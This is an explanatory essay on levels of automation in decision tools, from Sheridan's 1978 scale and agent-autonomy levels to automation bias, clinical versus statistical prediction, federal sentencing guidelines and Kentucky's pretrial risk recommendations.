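# Levels of automation in algorithmic decision tools, and how trust raises them

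## From advice to automatic decision: the range and the scales that measure it

Algorithmic decision tools are computer programs that turn data about people into a statistic, score, proposal or finished decision that an organisation can act on. Courts, welfare agencies, police forces, banks and hospitals use them. Some use machine learning, while others are little more than a points table that a clerk could fill in by hand. For the person whose case is being decided, the method often matters less than the level of automation, which is researchers' term for how much of a decision a machine makes or carries out, from none to all of it. A tool's level can rise without any change to the program, because it depends partly on how closely people check the output.

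### One program, four arrangements

Suppose a benefits office that pays housing support has a program built from old claims. For each new claim, the program estimates the chance that the claimant does not qualify. The office could use the program in four ways.

A benefits agency could use an algorithmic tool only to report on trends. A quarterly report might show managers that errors have risen among claimants whose working hours change from week to week, and they might rewrite the form in response. The report would contain no names, and officials would go on judging each claim as before.

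The program could make a recommendation on each claim. A recommendation is a proposal for one case that a person may accept or reject. The official sees "refuse", reads the file and decides. If the official pays the claim anyway, that is an override, a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation.

An agency could make the program's decision the default, meaning that it takes effect unless an official objects. For example, if the program marks a claim as refused, the official has five days to stop the refusal. If the official doesn't, the refusal letter goes out on the sixth day.

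Or the program could refuse the claim and send the letter without involving the official. This decision is fully automated because it takes effect on a person with no meaningful human judgement in that case. Lawyers dispute how much judgement counts as meaningful.

Each of these arrangements except the trend report needs a threshold, the score above which the tool recommends or takes an action. The program and its error rate can be the same in all of them, but they differ in what has to happen before a mistake reaches a claimant. An official has to agree with the mistake if the program only recommends, whereas a mistaken refusal that stands unless somebody objects can go through simply because the official is away. Officials keep full discretion, the freedom to choose between permitted decisions in a single case, under the trend report and lose it when the program decides alone.

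### Stated level and actual level

The office's manual might say that officials decide every claim and the program only advises. A tool's stated level is the level of automation described in the rules or by its maker. Its actual level is how automated it is in practice, which can be judged by how often and how well people question it.

An invented example shows how far practice can differ from the manual. Suppose the program makes recommendations on 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. Officials who read every file and spot four in five wrong recommendations stop 40 mistakes and let 10 through. If the same officials have so many claims that they open only one file in ten, roughly at random, they open about 5 of the wrong cases, catch 4 and let 46 through. The manual describes both situations in the same words, but the overloaded officials get nearly the same results as a program that decides alone,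 which would let all 50 through.

Trust does not determine which of these an office becomes. Trust is a person's belief that the tool will perform well, while reliance is whether the person follows or checks the tool's output. An official who distrusts the tool may still follow it because forty files are waiting and a supervisor queries every override, and a colleague who trusts it may still read the file.

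Following a tool is not a fault in itself. If the program is nearly always right and its mistakes are easy to undo, checking everything wastes time that other claimants need. Complacency is checking a tool less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is following a tool's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. An official can be complacent for a year without doing harm if the program makes no mistakes that year, but automation bias occurs only when the tool makes an error.

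### Ten levels, from an undersea robot

Scales of automation are older than any of these office tools. Researchers usually trace them to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology technical report on underwater vehicles that a person steers from a distance. Nobody at the time could build a robot that could do this work alone. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), levels were a way to gain some of the benefits of such a machine by having a human supervisor hand over parts of the job and watch.

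The original table ran to three pages, and most later authors print a condensed list. The version below paraphrases that list and adds the benefits office on the right.

| Level | What the computer does | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | Official works from the file alone |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Screen lists every outcome the rules allow |
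| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Screen lists the two or three likeliest |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Screen shows "refuse" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Official clicks "accept" and the letter goes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Letter goes on the sixth day unless stopped |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Official gets a copy of every letter |
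| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Official can look the letter up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | Official sees only cases the program selects |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | No official has any part |

The ten levels are unevenly spaced. The largest step is arguably between levels 5 and 6. If an official does not respond at level 5, the claim stays undecided, but at level 6 the system refuses it. From level 7 upwards nobody can prevent the decision, and the levels differ only in what a person finds out afterwards.

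The trend report does not fit the table. It offers no options on any claim, so on a strict reading the office that uses it is at level 1, the same as an office with no computer. Yet the report may change how every official there thinks about people with irregular hours. A scale that starts at the moment of choice leaves out any earlier influence a machine had on that choice.

### A separate level for each function

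Sheridan himself helped to fill this gap. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a profile of four levels instead of a single number. In training slides on the model, NASA describes the level of each function as the amount of a person's mental and physical work that the automation replaces.

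Parasuraman and his co-authors intended the model to help designers choose what to automate. A designer would first ask how a given profile affects the workload, vigilance and skills of the people involved, and their grasp of the situation. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action are secondary tests.

Three familiar tools show what the four levels bring out. Details vary from place to place, so the entries describe a typical version.

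| Tool | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime map | High: draws on recorded incidents | High: computes where they cluster | Low: a commander plans the patrols | None |
| Bail risk score | Medium to high: takes age and past record from files, sometimes adds an interview | High: turns them into a score | Low to medium: some versions also propose release or detention | None: a judge makes the order |
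| Speed camera | Full: measures speed and photographs the plate | Full: compares the speed with a threshold | High: a fixed rule leads to a fixed penalty | High: the system issues the notice, in some places after an official has looked at the photograph |

The crime map would rank very low on the ten-level list, and the bail score would reach about level 4 at most. The profile shows that both tools automate much of the work that comes before a decision. A judge who reads "high risk" has received a conclusion along with the facts, and may find it hard to set that conclusion aside and reason from the facts alone.

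The profile's four functions also don't show whether a tool's output concerns a group or a named person. The crime map and the bail score have nearly the same profile, although the map describes streets and the score describes one defendant, who may spend the night in a cell because of it. Anyone judging a tool has to assess that difference separately.

An experiment by Endsley and Kaber (1999), from the year before the model appeared, gives some reason to think that the split matters. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* divided control work in a similar way, into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty people ran a simulated control task under various divisions of labour, with occasional automation failures. Automating implementation helped performance most while everything worked, but taking people out of implementation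 made recovery worse when the automation failed. Automating selection lowered workload and improved situation awareness, yet hardly improved results. Oddly, when human and computer generated options jointly, they did worse than either did alone. This was one laboratory task with a small group, so the rankings may not hold for other tasks or groups, but a single number from 1 to 10 would not have shown any of them.

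### Drivers and users of agents

The best-known scale today is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels in its standard J3016, from 0 (the driver does everything) to 5 (the vehicle drives itself anywhere a person could). Unlike the older scales, it explicitly specifies who must watch the road and who must step in. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise all the time. At level 3, the driver may stop supervising under set conditions but must take over when the car signals them to.

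The stated level of a level 2 system assumes that the driver supervises the car, but drivers do not always do so. When a driver stops paying attention, the car drives unsupervised, which it was not designed to do. Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino (2021), in *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use*, describe inattention as a known risk of level 2 systems and recommend that the car monitor the driver for signs of it.

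A further scale covers AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan and take actions such as browsing or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. An operator plans and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its part at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

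The main contribution of Feng and colleagues is to separate autonomy from ability. A very capable agent can run at a low level of autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each step, and a simple one can run unattended on a narrow task. Someone therefore chooses the level and can be held responsible for that choice. Feng and colleagues also recognize the weakness of the approver's role, and list how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question. The makers of coding agents have since had to face this problem in practice.

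Their proposal for measuring the level is less convincing. An evaluator would run the agent with no user, then increase user involvement until the agent passes a set score, and assign the level from the help it needed. But an agent may fail alone because it is weak or because its developers built it to wait for permission, and this procedure could give both kinds of agent the same level. It would also measure how much involvement the agent needs to succeed, which is quite different from how much attention a tired user will give it.

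### The dispute over levels

The spread of these scales surprised even Sheridan, who remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". Johnson and colleagues, who quote the remark, attribute this to later researchers applying the 1978 table to whole systems in which people and machines work together for hours, although its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step".

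Several of their objections apply directly to an office. One is that a higher level does not necessarily give the machine more power. If the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were, the filter may in effect make the decision. A program that picks 30 benefit claims out of 1,000 for officials to investigate, and leaves every verdict to them, would score low on the ten-level list, even though it has decided that nobody will look at the other 970.

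Another objection is that "autonomy" conflates self-sufficiency (the ability to do the task without help) with self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A machine that can do every part of a job but starts only on a person's order is fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed, a difference that a label such as "semi-autonomous" conceals.

They also object that the levels present work as a sequence of turns. At level 6 in the 1978 table, the computer informs the person in time to stop the action, which assumes that the person is watching while the computer works. But they point out that the table contains no function for stopping. This is a serious omission for an arrangement in which a decision stands unless somebody objects.

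Johnson and his co-authors would replace levels with an analysis of what the person and the machine need from each other at each step. An official who must approve a refusal, for example, needs the reasons for it and some idea of how confident the program is. Unlike a level number, this analysis shows at once what would be lost if the office removed a step. However, it doesn't produce a short label to put in a rule or a contract.

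Another criticism concerns whether a tool's level helps a designer predict how people will perform with it, as it should if levels are to guide design. The leading claim of this kind is that more automation improves performance and lightens the workload while the tool works, but makes things worse when the tool fails, because people have lost track of what is going on. This is called the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Christopher Wickens, who co-wrote the 2000 model, and colleagues found this pattern in a 2014 pooled analysis of 18 studies.

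Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear control rooms, doubt that it holds for experienced people in complicated jobs. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies used participants other than students. In those four, the correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was perfectly positive once, strongly negative once and zero twice. They add that practitioners have tried levels and given them up. Several airlines wrote policies around a ladder of levels, then dropped it because pilots switch automatic systems on and off in combinations that fit no single order. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on the idea asked whether anybody present found it useful, and nobody did.

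Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they concluded that the results did not support the effect. The reply from Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, lists five faults, one of which is hard to dismiss. The effect concerns what happens when the software itself is wrong or missing, but in the simulator a valve failed while the software guiding the operators kept working. Working software should help people deal with a broken valve. Wickens and colleagues add that the study did not measure routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings did point towards a loss of touch with the process as automation rose. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning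 answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion.

This evidence seems to support the effect reasonably well for simple laboratory tasks but leaves it unsettled for expert work. Neither side's evidence applies closely to a benefits office. The professionals in these studies were mostly flying aircraft, directing air traffic or running plant in a simulator, where a failure tends to show on the instruments, whereas no alarm goes off when a claim is wrongly refused.

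David Kaber, Endsley's co-author in 1999, has made the fullest defence of levels, in an article that opened a 2018 journal issue on the subject. He concedes a good deal. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that he notes the criticism that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. According to his critics, he argues that levels are handy and that the field should not discard them before it has something better. Jamieson and Skraaning call the second argument false because the lack of a replacement does not make a theory predict well.

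A year later, Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, treated levels as one of several design methods. At the concept stage, designers would use levels to list the feasible ways of dividing work between person and machine and to predict the results. In detailed design, they would consider a fuller version of the levels, with predictions based on benchmarks or data from older systems, alongside other methods such as the one Johnson's group proposes. For testing prototypes, Kaber recommends only the other methods. Listing the options is easy to defend, but predicting the results requires the predictive power that Jamieson and Skraaning doubt. Sheridan wrote in the same 2018 issue that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective".

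The levels need care even when used only as labels. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* reports that experts can struggle to tell neighbouring levels apart. Labels also do not carry over between industries, and the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) warns about applying car levels to ships. Still, a rule-maker can use level 5 of the 1978 list to state precisely that no refusal may go out without an official's approval. Levels work well enough for writing down what an arrangement permits, but problems arise when people read them as a description of what happens.

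### Whether the person is deciding

All of these scales record who may choose, who may stop an action, who must watch, and who is told afterwards. An official at level 5 who studies each file has the same permissions as one who clicks "accept" every four seconds. Feng and colleagues come close to this point when they compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that needs a user's approval. They write that the risks are similar if a simple approval is the only difference.

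People may also not know what their role is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study in which people using AI agents were unsure of their role, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. Such a user might be willing to exercise judgement but still fail to take over when needed.

Counting how often officials agree with a tool is a misleading way to measure its actual level of automation. In the example of 1,000 claims with 50 wrong recommendations, assume that officials never overrule a correct one. Careful readers, who catch 40 mistakes, agree with the program 960 times, and hurried readers, who catch 4, agree 996 times. If the program improves and gets only 10 claims wrong, careful readers who catch 8 of those agree 992 times, almost as often as the hurried readers did before. To find a tool's actual level, somebody has to establish independently which recommendations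 were wrong, and then count how many of them the officials stopped.

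## Advice about groups: rates, guidelines and maps

The benefits office's trend report is population-level advice, which describes a group and leaves the decision in each case to a person. An analyst produces it by counting. If checks on last year's 10,000 housing claims found 500 claimants who did not qualify, the rate is 5%. This is a base rate, the share of a group in which an outcome occurred. It includes only the errors that the checks found, and it depends on which claims and what period the analyst chose.

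Managers can use a base rate to improve a form without knowing anything about the next claimant. It is harder for an official reviewing a single file to work out what the rate means for that file.

### Choosing the reference group

Suppose a claimant works irregular hours, has received support for three years without an error, and shares her home with an adult son. She belongs to several groups, and each has its own rate.

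| Group (invented figures) | Past claims | Did not qualify | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Irregular hours | 1,500 | 180 | 12% |
| Three years without an error | 3,000 | 60 | 2% |
| Both of these | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Both, and lives with an adult child | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |

An official could correctly quote either 2% or 12% for the same woman. Using the narrowest group that fits her takes in most of what the office knows, but narrow groups are small, so their rates are uncertain. The 6% is based on 200 claims, and with the usual 95% margin the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%. For the last row, which has eight claims, the range is about 2% to 47%. Statistical models can reduce this uncertainty by adding data from larger groups, though somebody still has to choose how much weight to give that data.

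Even a reliable rate is not enough to decide her case. If officials refused everyone in the 6% row, they would turn away 188 people who qualify to stop 12 who do not. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the rate does not measure.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reprints a 1942 passage in which the psychologist Gordon Allport took the objection further. Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. He either will or won't reoffend, Allport thought, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could tell which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered doctors who reasoned this way that if every patient were unique, a doctor's own experience would be worthless too, because it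 consists of earlier patients.

Hill's reply is stronger in practice, because no official has the complete knowledge that Allport imagined. But it shows only that everybody reasons from groups, not whether a printed table does this better than an experienced person's memory.

### Experts against formulas

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, collected the early evidence in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared specialists' informal judgement with fixed rules for combining facts, on questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The rules seldom predicted less accurately than the specialists, and often did better.

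Later reviews agree. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons. By Recht's account, the mechanical rule was more accurate by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and the experts were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. A 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions. Statistics did better in 52%, the two were roughly level in 38%, and the experts did better in 10%. A tie also favours the formula if it costs less to run.

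*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes 743 parole decisions made in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s. The parole board followed its interviewer's recommendation in all but one. About a quarter of the people it released failed within a year, and the interviewers' risk ratings were almost useless for predicting which ones, with no correlation above .06. A formula using offence type, past convictions and breaches of prison rules reached .22, which is better but accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. The comparison is also a little unfair to the interviewers, because nobody could observe how the people refused parole on their advice would have behaved.

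Experts can predict less accurately than a formula even when they have more information. Researchers have split expert judgements into a part that a simple weighted sum of the facts can reproduce, a consistent remainder that might be intuition, and random variation. According to Dawes and colleagues, only the weighted-sum part correlates with what later happens. The formula does better because it keeps only that part.

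Recht adds an explanation that is close to a proof. Suppose a share *q* of a group has some outcome, and a forecaster gives everyone in the group the same probability *p*. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Its average here is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For the claimants with irregular hours, a forecast of 12% scores 0.106, a forecast of zero scores 0.12 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Judging forecasts by their average error therefore makes the group's rate the best forecast, and Recht concludes that the contest was "rigged" in favour of statistics.

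The proof uses rates that nobody knows until the outcomes are in, and a formula built on old cases approximates those rates only while new cases resemble the old ones. The proof also assumes that the forecaster makes the same forecast for everyone with the same recorded facts, so it does not apply to an expert who knows something outside the record.

### The broken leg

Meehl gave an example in which a person knows something that a formula leaves out. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A formula based only on his habits still gives a 90% chance that he will go, while anyone who has seen the cast would put the chance near zero.

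Meehl accepted that people notice exceptions such as a broken leg, but he said somebody should count how often they are right when they say a case is different. Unlike a real broken leg, most of the exceptions experts think they see are neither obvious nor nearly decisive.

When a question has two possible answers, an override is right only if the formula is wrong, so overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them correct the formula's mistakes. Suppose a formula gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. If an official overrides it in 60 cases and is right in 20, that removes 20 errors and adds 40, leaving 120. If the official overrides it only in the 15 clearest cases and is right in 12, that removes 12 errors and adds 3, leaving 91.

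Some evidence suggests that people depart from formulas too readily. In one experiment that Dawes and colleagues describe, participants picking the winners of a baseball award learned of a rule that was right 70% of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less, and both groups did worse than the rule alone. An earlier study of psychiatric diagnosis had a similar result, though Dawes and colleagues warn that researchers have tested this in only a few settings.

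Dawes also looked for exceptions that a formula would miss in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, where a formula screened out weak applicants. He told the other committee members that they would see only applicants who had passed the screen, then secretly added some who had failed but had strengths that grades and test scores missed. Nobody noticed, and none of the added applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. The screen therefore rarely changed what the committee would have done, though this test could not establish whether the added applicants would have done well.

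Some of the cases in which people predict better than formulas come from medicine. In one study, a specialist who had examined intensive-care patients in person predicted better than the APACHE-II scoring system. A later version of the system predicted survival better than such judgements. People seem most likely to have an advantage where they can observe something that the record omits, and a formula can do as well once somebody records it.

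### From parole tables to sentencing ranges

Parole boards adopted formulas early, and their history shows how a rate for a group can become a rule for one person. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) recounts that Illinois held over seven thousand prisoners in the mid-1920s, and that the few officials who decided on parole spent two or three minutes with each inmate they saw. The board's chairman asked for a study, which the sociologist Ernest Burgess co-wrote. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and work record, and scored each man by how many were favourable.

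Of the 68 men with 16 points or more, one reoffended. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. The second group is again small, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the high eighties in percentage terms. Burgess also compared the method with two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of success were right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists, and its predictions of failure were right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the table classified everyone.

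A board member reading this table could see the rate and the number of men it was based on. Later versions tied the number more closely to the decision. The federal parole board tried out a points scale, the Salient Factor Score, in 1972 and made it the main instrument for its decisions in October 1973 (Maxfield, Harer and colleagues, 2005, *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category*).

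Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission in 1984 to write guidelines for federal judges, and the first manual appeared in 1987. The Commission had no time to test its own prediction tool, so it borrowed heavily from the parole score. Under its rules, a past prison sentence of more than 13 months adds three points, one of 60 days to 13 months adds two, and a lesser sentence adds one, up to a limit. In an example from Maxfield and colleagues, a defendant with one sentence of probation, two of six months and one of 18 months has eight points.

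The points put the defendant in one of six categories, and a grid combines the category with the seriousness of the offence to give a sentencing range in months. In the 2004 manual, an offence at level 20 carried 33 to 41 months in the lowest category and 51 to 63 months for a defendant with eight points. The reoffending rate no longer appears in the calculation. The range is only partly a prediction, because the Commission wanted the points to reflect blame as well as risk, and it left out age on policy grounds although age predicts reoffending well.

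The law also required judges to sentence within the guidelines' range unless they could justify one of a limited set of departures, so a scale developed from parole statistics now restricted their discretion over individual defendants.

### What judges did when the range became advice

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Judges still had to calculate the range, but they could choose a sentence outside it more freely. According to U.S. Sentencing Commission statistics, roughly seven in ten sentences fell within the range in the year before the ruling, and roughly six in ten did in the three years after it. Even that fall may overstate the ruling's effect, because the starting share was unusually high. Congress had restricted lenient departures in the PROTECT Act of 2003, and the Commission analyses the months after that law as a separate period.

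The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Booker Report 2012* (2012) found that when judges sentenced below the guideline range, the average size of their reductions varied widely in every period and did not appear to change in response to legislation or Supreme Court rulings. In some districts, however, judges with similar caseloads differed widely in how often they went below the range without a request from the prosecution.

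The share of sentences within the guideline range has changed a good deal since. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* gives 48.6% for 2016, a low of 41.9% for 2022 and 51.5% for 2025. Prosecutors supported many of the sentences outside the range. In 2025 judges went below the range without such support in about 19% of cases and above it in about 5%.

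The national figure also depends on which cases reach court. Immigration offences made up 38% of the 2025 total, and 70% of the sentences for them fell within the range. Without them, the national share drops to about 40%. The share within the range also varied by district. It was 76% in the Western District of Texas and 12% in the Northern District of California.

These percentages don't measure reliance exactly, since a judge may independently reach a sentence within the range. Still, the guidelines' stated level changed in a day from a rule to advice, but practice changed much less. One likely reason is that every judge must work out the range before deciding anything else. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) still calls the guidelines the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence.

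### Maps that stay with places

Hot-spot maps, the crime maps commanders use to plan patrols, show how advice about a group can stay at the group level. An analyst divides a city into small areas, counts the recorded crimes in each, and marks the areas above a threshold. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* uses such patrol rules as an example of automation in which a computer finds the rule in past data, though people may still apply it by hand.

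The map suits this decision because, unlike a bail score, it requires no judgement about a particular person. It can still mislead. Officers find more drug offences where they patrol more, so drug offence counts partly reflect where they patrolled before. This affects burglary counts less, because victims usually report burglaries themselves.

Treating the map as evidence about a person is a much larger mistake. Suppose the worst street in a city has 50 robberies a year and 4,000 people walk down it each day. That is one robbery for about every 29,000 walks, so an officer has good reason to be on the street but almost none to suspect a particular pedestrian. From the 1970s, American police increasingly used criminal profiles, which Harcourt describes as linking crimes to the traits of groups in order to pick out individual suspects.

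American law keeps the two uses only partly separate. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) the Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area does not by itself justify a stop, but it allowed officers to count the area alongside other grounds, such as sudden flight. An officer can therefore use a street's crime rate to help justify stopping one person walking down it.

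## Scores and recommendations about one person

A risk score applies a group's rates to one person. In Kentucky in early 2011, court employees called pretrial officers interviewed people after their arrest, filled in a form of twelve yes-or-no questions, and telephoned a judge within 24 hours. The officer described the alleged offence and could add that the defendant was at low, moderate or high risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether to require money bail, a sum a defendant must post to leave jail.

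### From a record to a recommendation

McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, gives the points for each answer. An invented defendant might score as follows.

| What the officer records | Points |
|---|---|
| Another criminal case is pending | 7 |
| He once missed a court date on a misdemeanour charge | 2 |
| He has misdemeanour convictions | 2 |
| He has a felony conviction | 1 |
| He is on probation for that felony | 1 |
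| The officer could not verify that he has enough to live on | 1 |
| The other six questions | 0 |
| **Total** | **14** |

Kentucky classed scores of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, so this man is high risk. If his employer had answered the phone and confirmed his wages, he would have scored 13 and been classed as moderate.

The state's pretrial agency built the form from its own past cases using regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each recorded fact raises or lowers the chance of an outcome. Analysts can then predict a new defendant's probability of missing court or being arrested again from how often past defendants with the same point total did so. Kentucky's judges heard only the band, not the probability or the points, so a defendant with 6 points sounded the same as one with 13. They could tell that "moderate" was worse than "low",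 but not how many moderate defendants in a hundred would miss court.

A risk band is a prediction, and it becomes a recommendation when somebody attaches an action to it. Kentucky's legislature did this in June 2011, when it recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls this step a "normative mapping" and notes that the same predictions are compatible with many different recommendations.

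The last step is to word the score as a recommendation. In Virginia, where courts use a similar score at sentencing, the judge gets a cover sheet with a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which is ticked if the score is low. The score itself is further back in the worksheets.

### Where the threshold comes from

A formula can express the choice of threshold. Suppose the benefits office's program estimates a probability *p* that a claim is wrong, and the office can investigate the claim or pay it. Investigating a sound claim is a false positive, with cost *C*_FP, and paying a wrong one is a false negative, with cost *C*_FN. The formula treats correct decisions as having no cost.

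If the office investigates, it makes a mistake only when the claim is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP. If it pays, its expected cost is *p* × *C*_FN. Investigating is cheaper when

*p* × *C*_FN > (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

If a needless investigation counts as a loss of 1 and a missed error as a loss of 3, the threshold for investigating is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. A claim with a 30% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 0.7 if the office investigates and 0.9 if it pays, so the program recommends investigating. If a new manager decides that needless investigations are the worse mistake and swaps the two losses, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the program recommends paying the same claim.

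The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so anyone who knows the threshold can work out the ratio. A threshold of 0.2, for instance, makes sense only if a missed error is four times as bad as a needless investigation. Whoever set the costs made a policy choice, but an official whose screen shows "investigate" usually sees neither the threshold nor the ratio. She might accept that the claim has a 30% chance of being wrong and still think the office is too quick to investigate, but she couldn't tell from the screen that her disagreement is with the threshold.

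The formula also assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that a mistake is equally harmful for every claimant. A delayed payment does more harm to a claimant with no savings, which is a reason to require a higher probability before investigating her, instead of using a single threshold for the whole office.

Legislatures tend to set their thresholds in other ways, and neither Kentucky's nor Virginia's follows from the predictions alone. Kentucky's recommendation covered 90% of cases, although judges had been releasing only about a third of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that matching the judges' existing practice would have required a threshold of 4 points instead of 14. Virginia's legislature wanted to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, so the state's sentencing commission chose the threshold score that separated out the lowest-risk quarter.

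### What a label adds to the facts

Most organisations introduce the prediction and the recommendation together, so it is hard to tell how much the recommendation itself matters. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, separated the two in a randomised trial of Medicare Part D, the subsidised drug insurance that private companies sell to older and disabled Americans. They invited 29,451 patients of a medical group in California, who could choose from 22 plans, and 1,185 enrolled in the trial.

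A control group of 384 people got links to public sources of help. Another 391 used an online tool that imported their prescriptions and listed every plan with their estimated yearly cost and the plan's official quality rating. The remaining 410 used the same tool with an "expert" score beside each plan and the top three marked "recommended for you". The score was calculated only from the cost and the quality rating, which both versions displayed, so the label added only the designers' view of how to weigh cost against quality.

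In the control group, 28% switched plans. The recommendation raised that share by 8 percentage points. The information alone raised it by 1 point, which could easily be chance. People offered the recommendation also chose plans that cut their expected costs by $94 more than the control group's choices did. However, the difference in switching between the two versions of the tool is significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual standard.

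The share of people who ended up in one of the three top-scoring plans rose by 5 or 6 percentage points with either version, although neither increase is statistically firm. The results may be similar because both versions listed the plans in order of the hidden score. Bundorf and colleagues did this so that the order would not explain any difference between the versions, but the order of a list can act as a recommendation, so the "information only" group also received some steering.

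People offered the label still thought about their choices. They were 8 percentage points more likely than the control group to spend over an hour choosing, and they used the tool more intensively than people given the facts alone. However, they were choosing for themselves, with their own money at stake. The trial also covered only one enrolment season and a fairly wealthy group of patients, so it can't show whether people would keep following the label in later years.

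### Kentucky: the same scores with advice attached

Kentucky's 2011 law allows a similar comparison among professionals who decide about other people. The scoring stayed the same from March 2011 to June 2013, but the recommendation began on June 8, 2011. A judge who disagreed with it only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk."

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from this period. High-risk defendants had no recommendation before or after the law, so they show what would probably have happened without one. Compared with them, the rate at which low- and moderate-risk defendants got release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31%.

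The recommendation may not account for all of this, because the law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional. Albright therefore looked at defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 points more likely to get release without money bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and because fewer of those just below the line had felony convictions. The recommendation can therefore have added at most 6.2 points, the difference between the two gaps, for these borderline cases.

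To estimate the smallest effect the recommendation could have had, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges were already using the labels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of at least 4.6 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the line were released without money bail, so the recommendation raised the chance of such release by about 30 to 40%.

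A simpler and perhaps more convincing check is to look at defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and scored zero. A judge can see without a form that these people are low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

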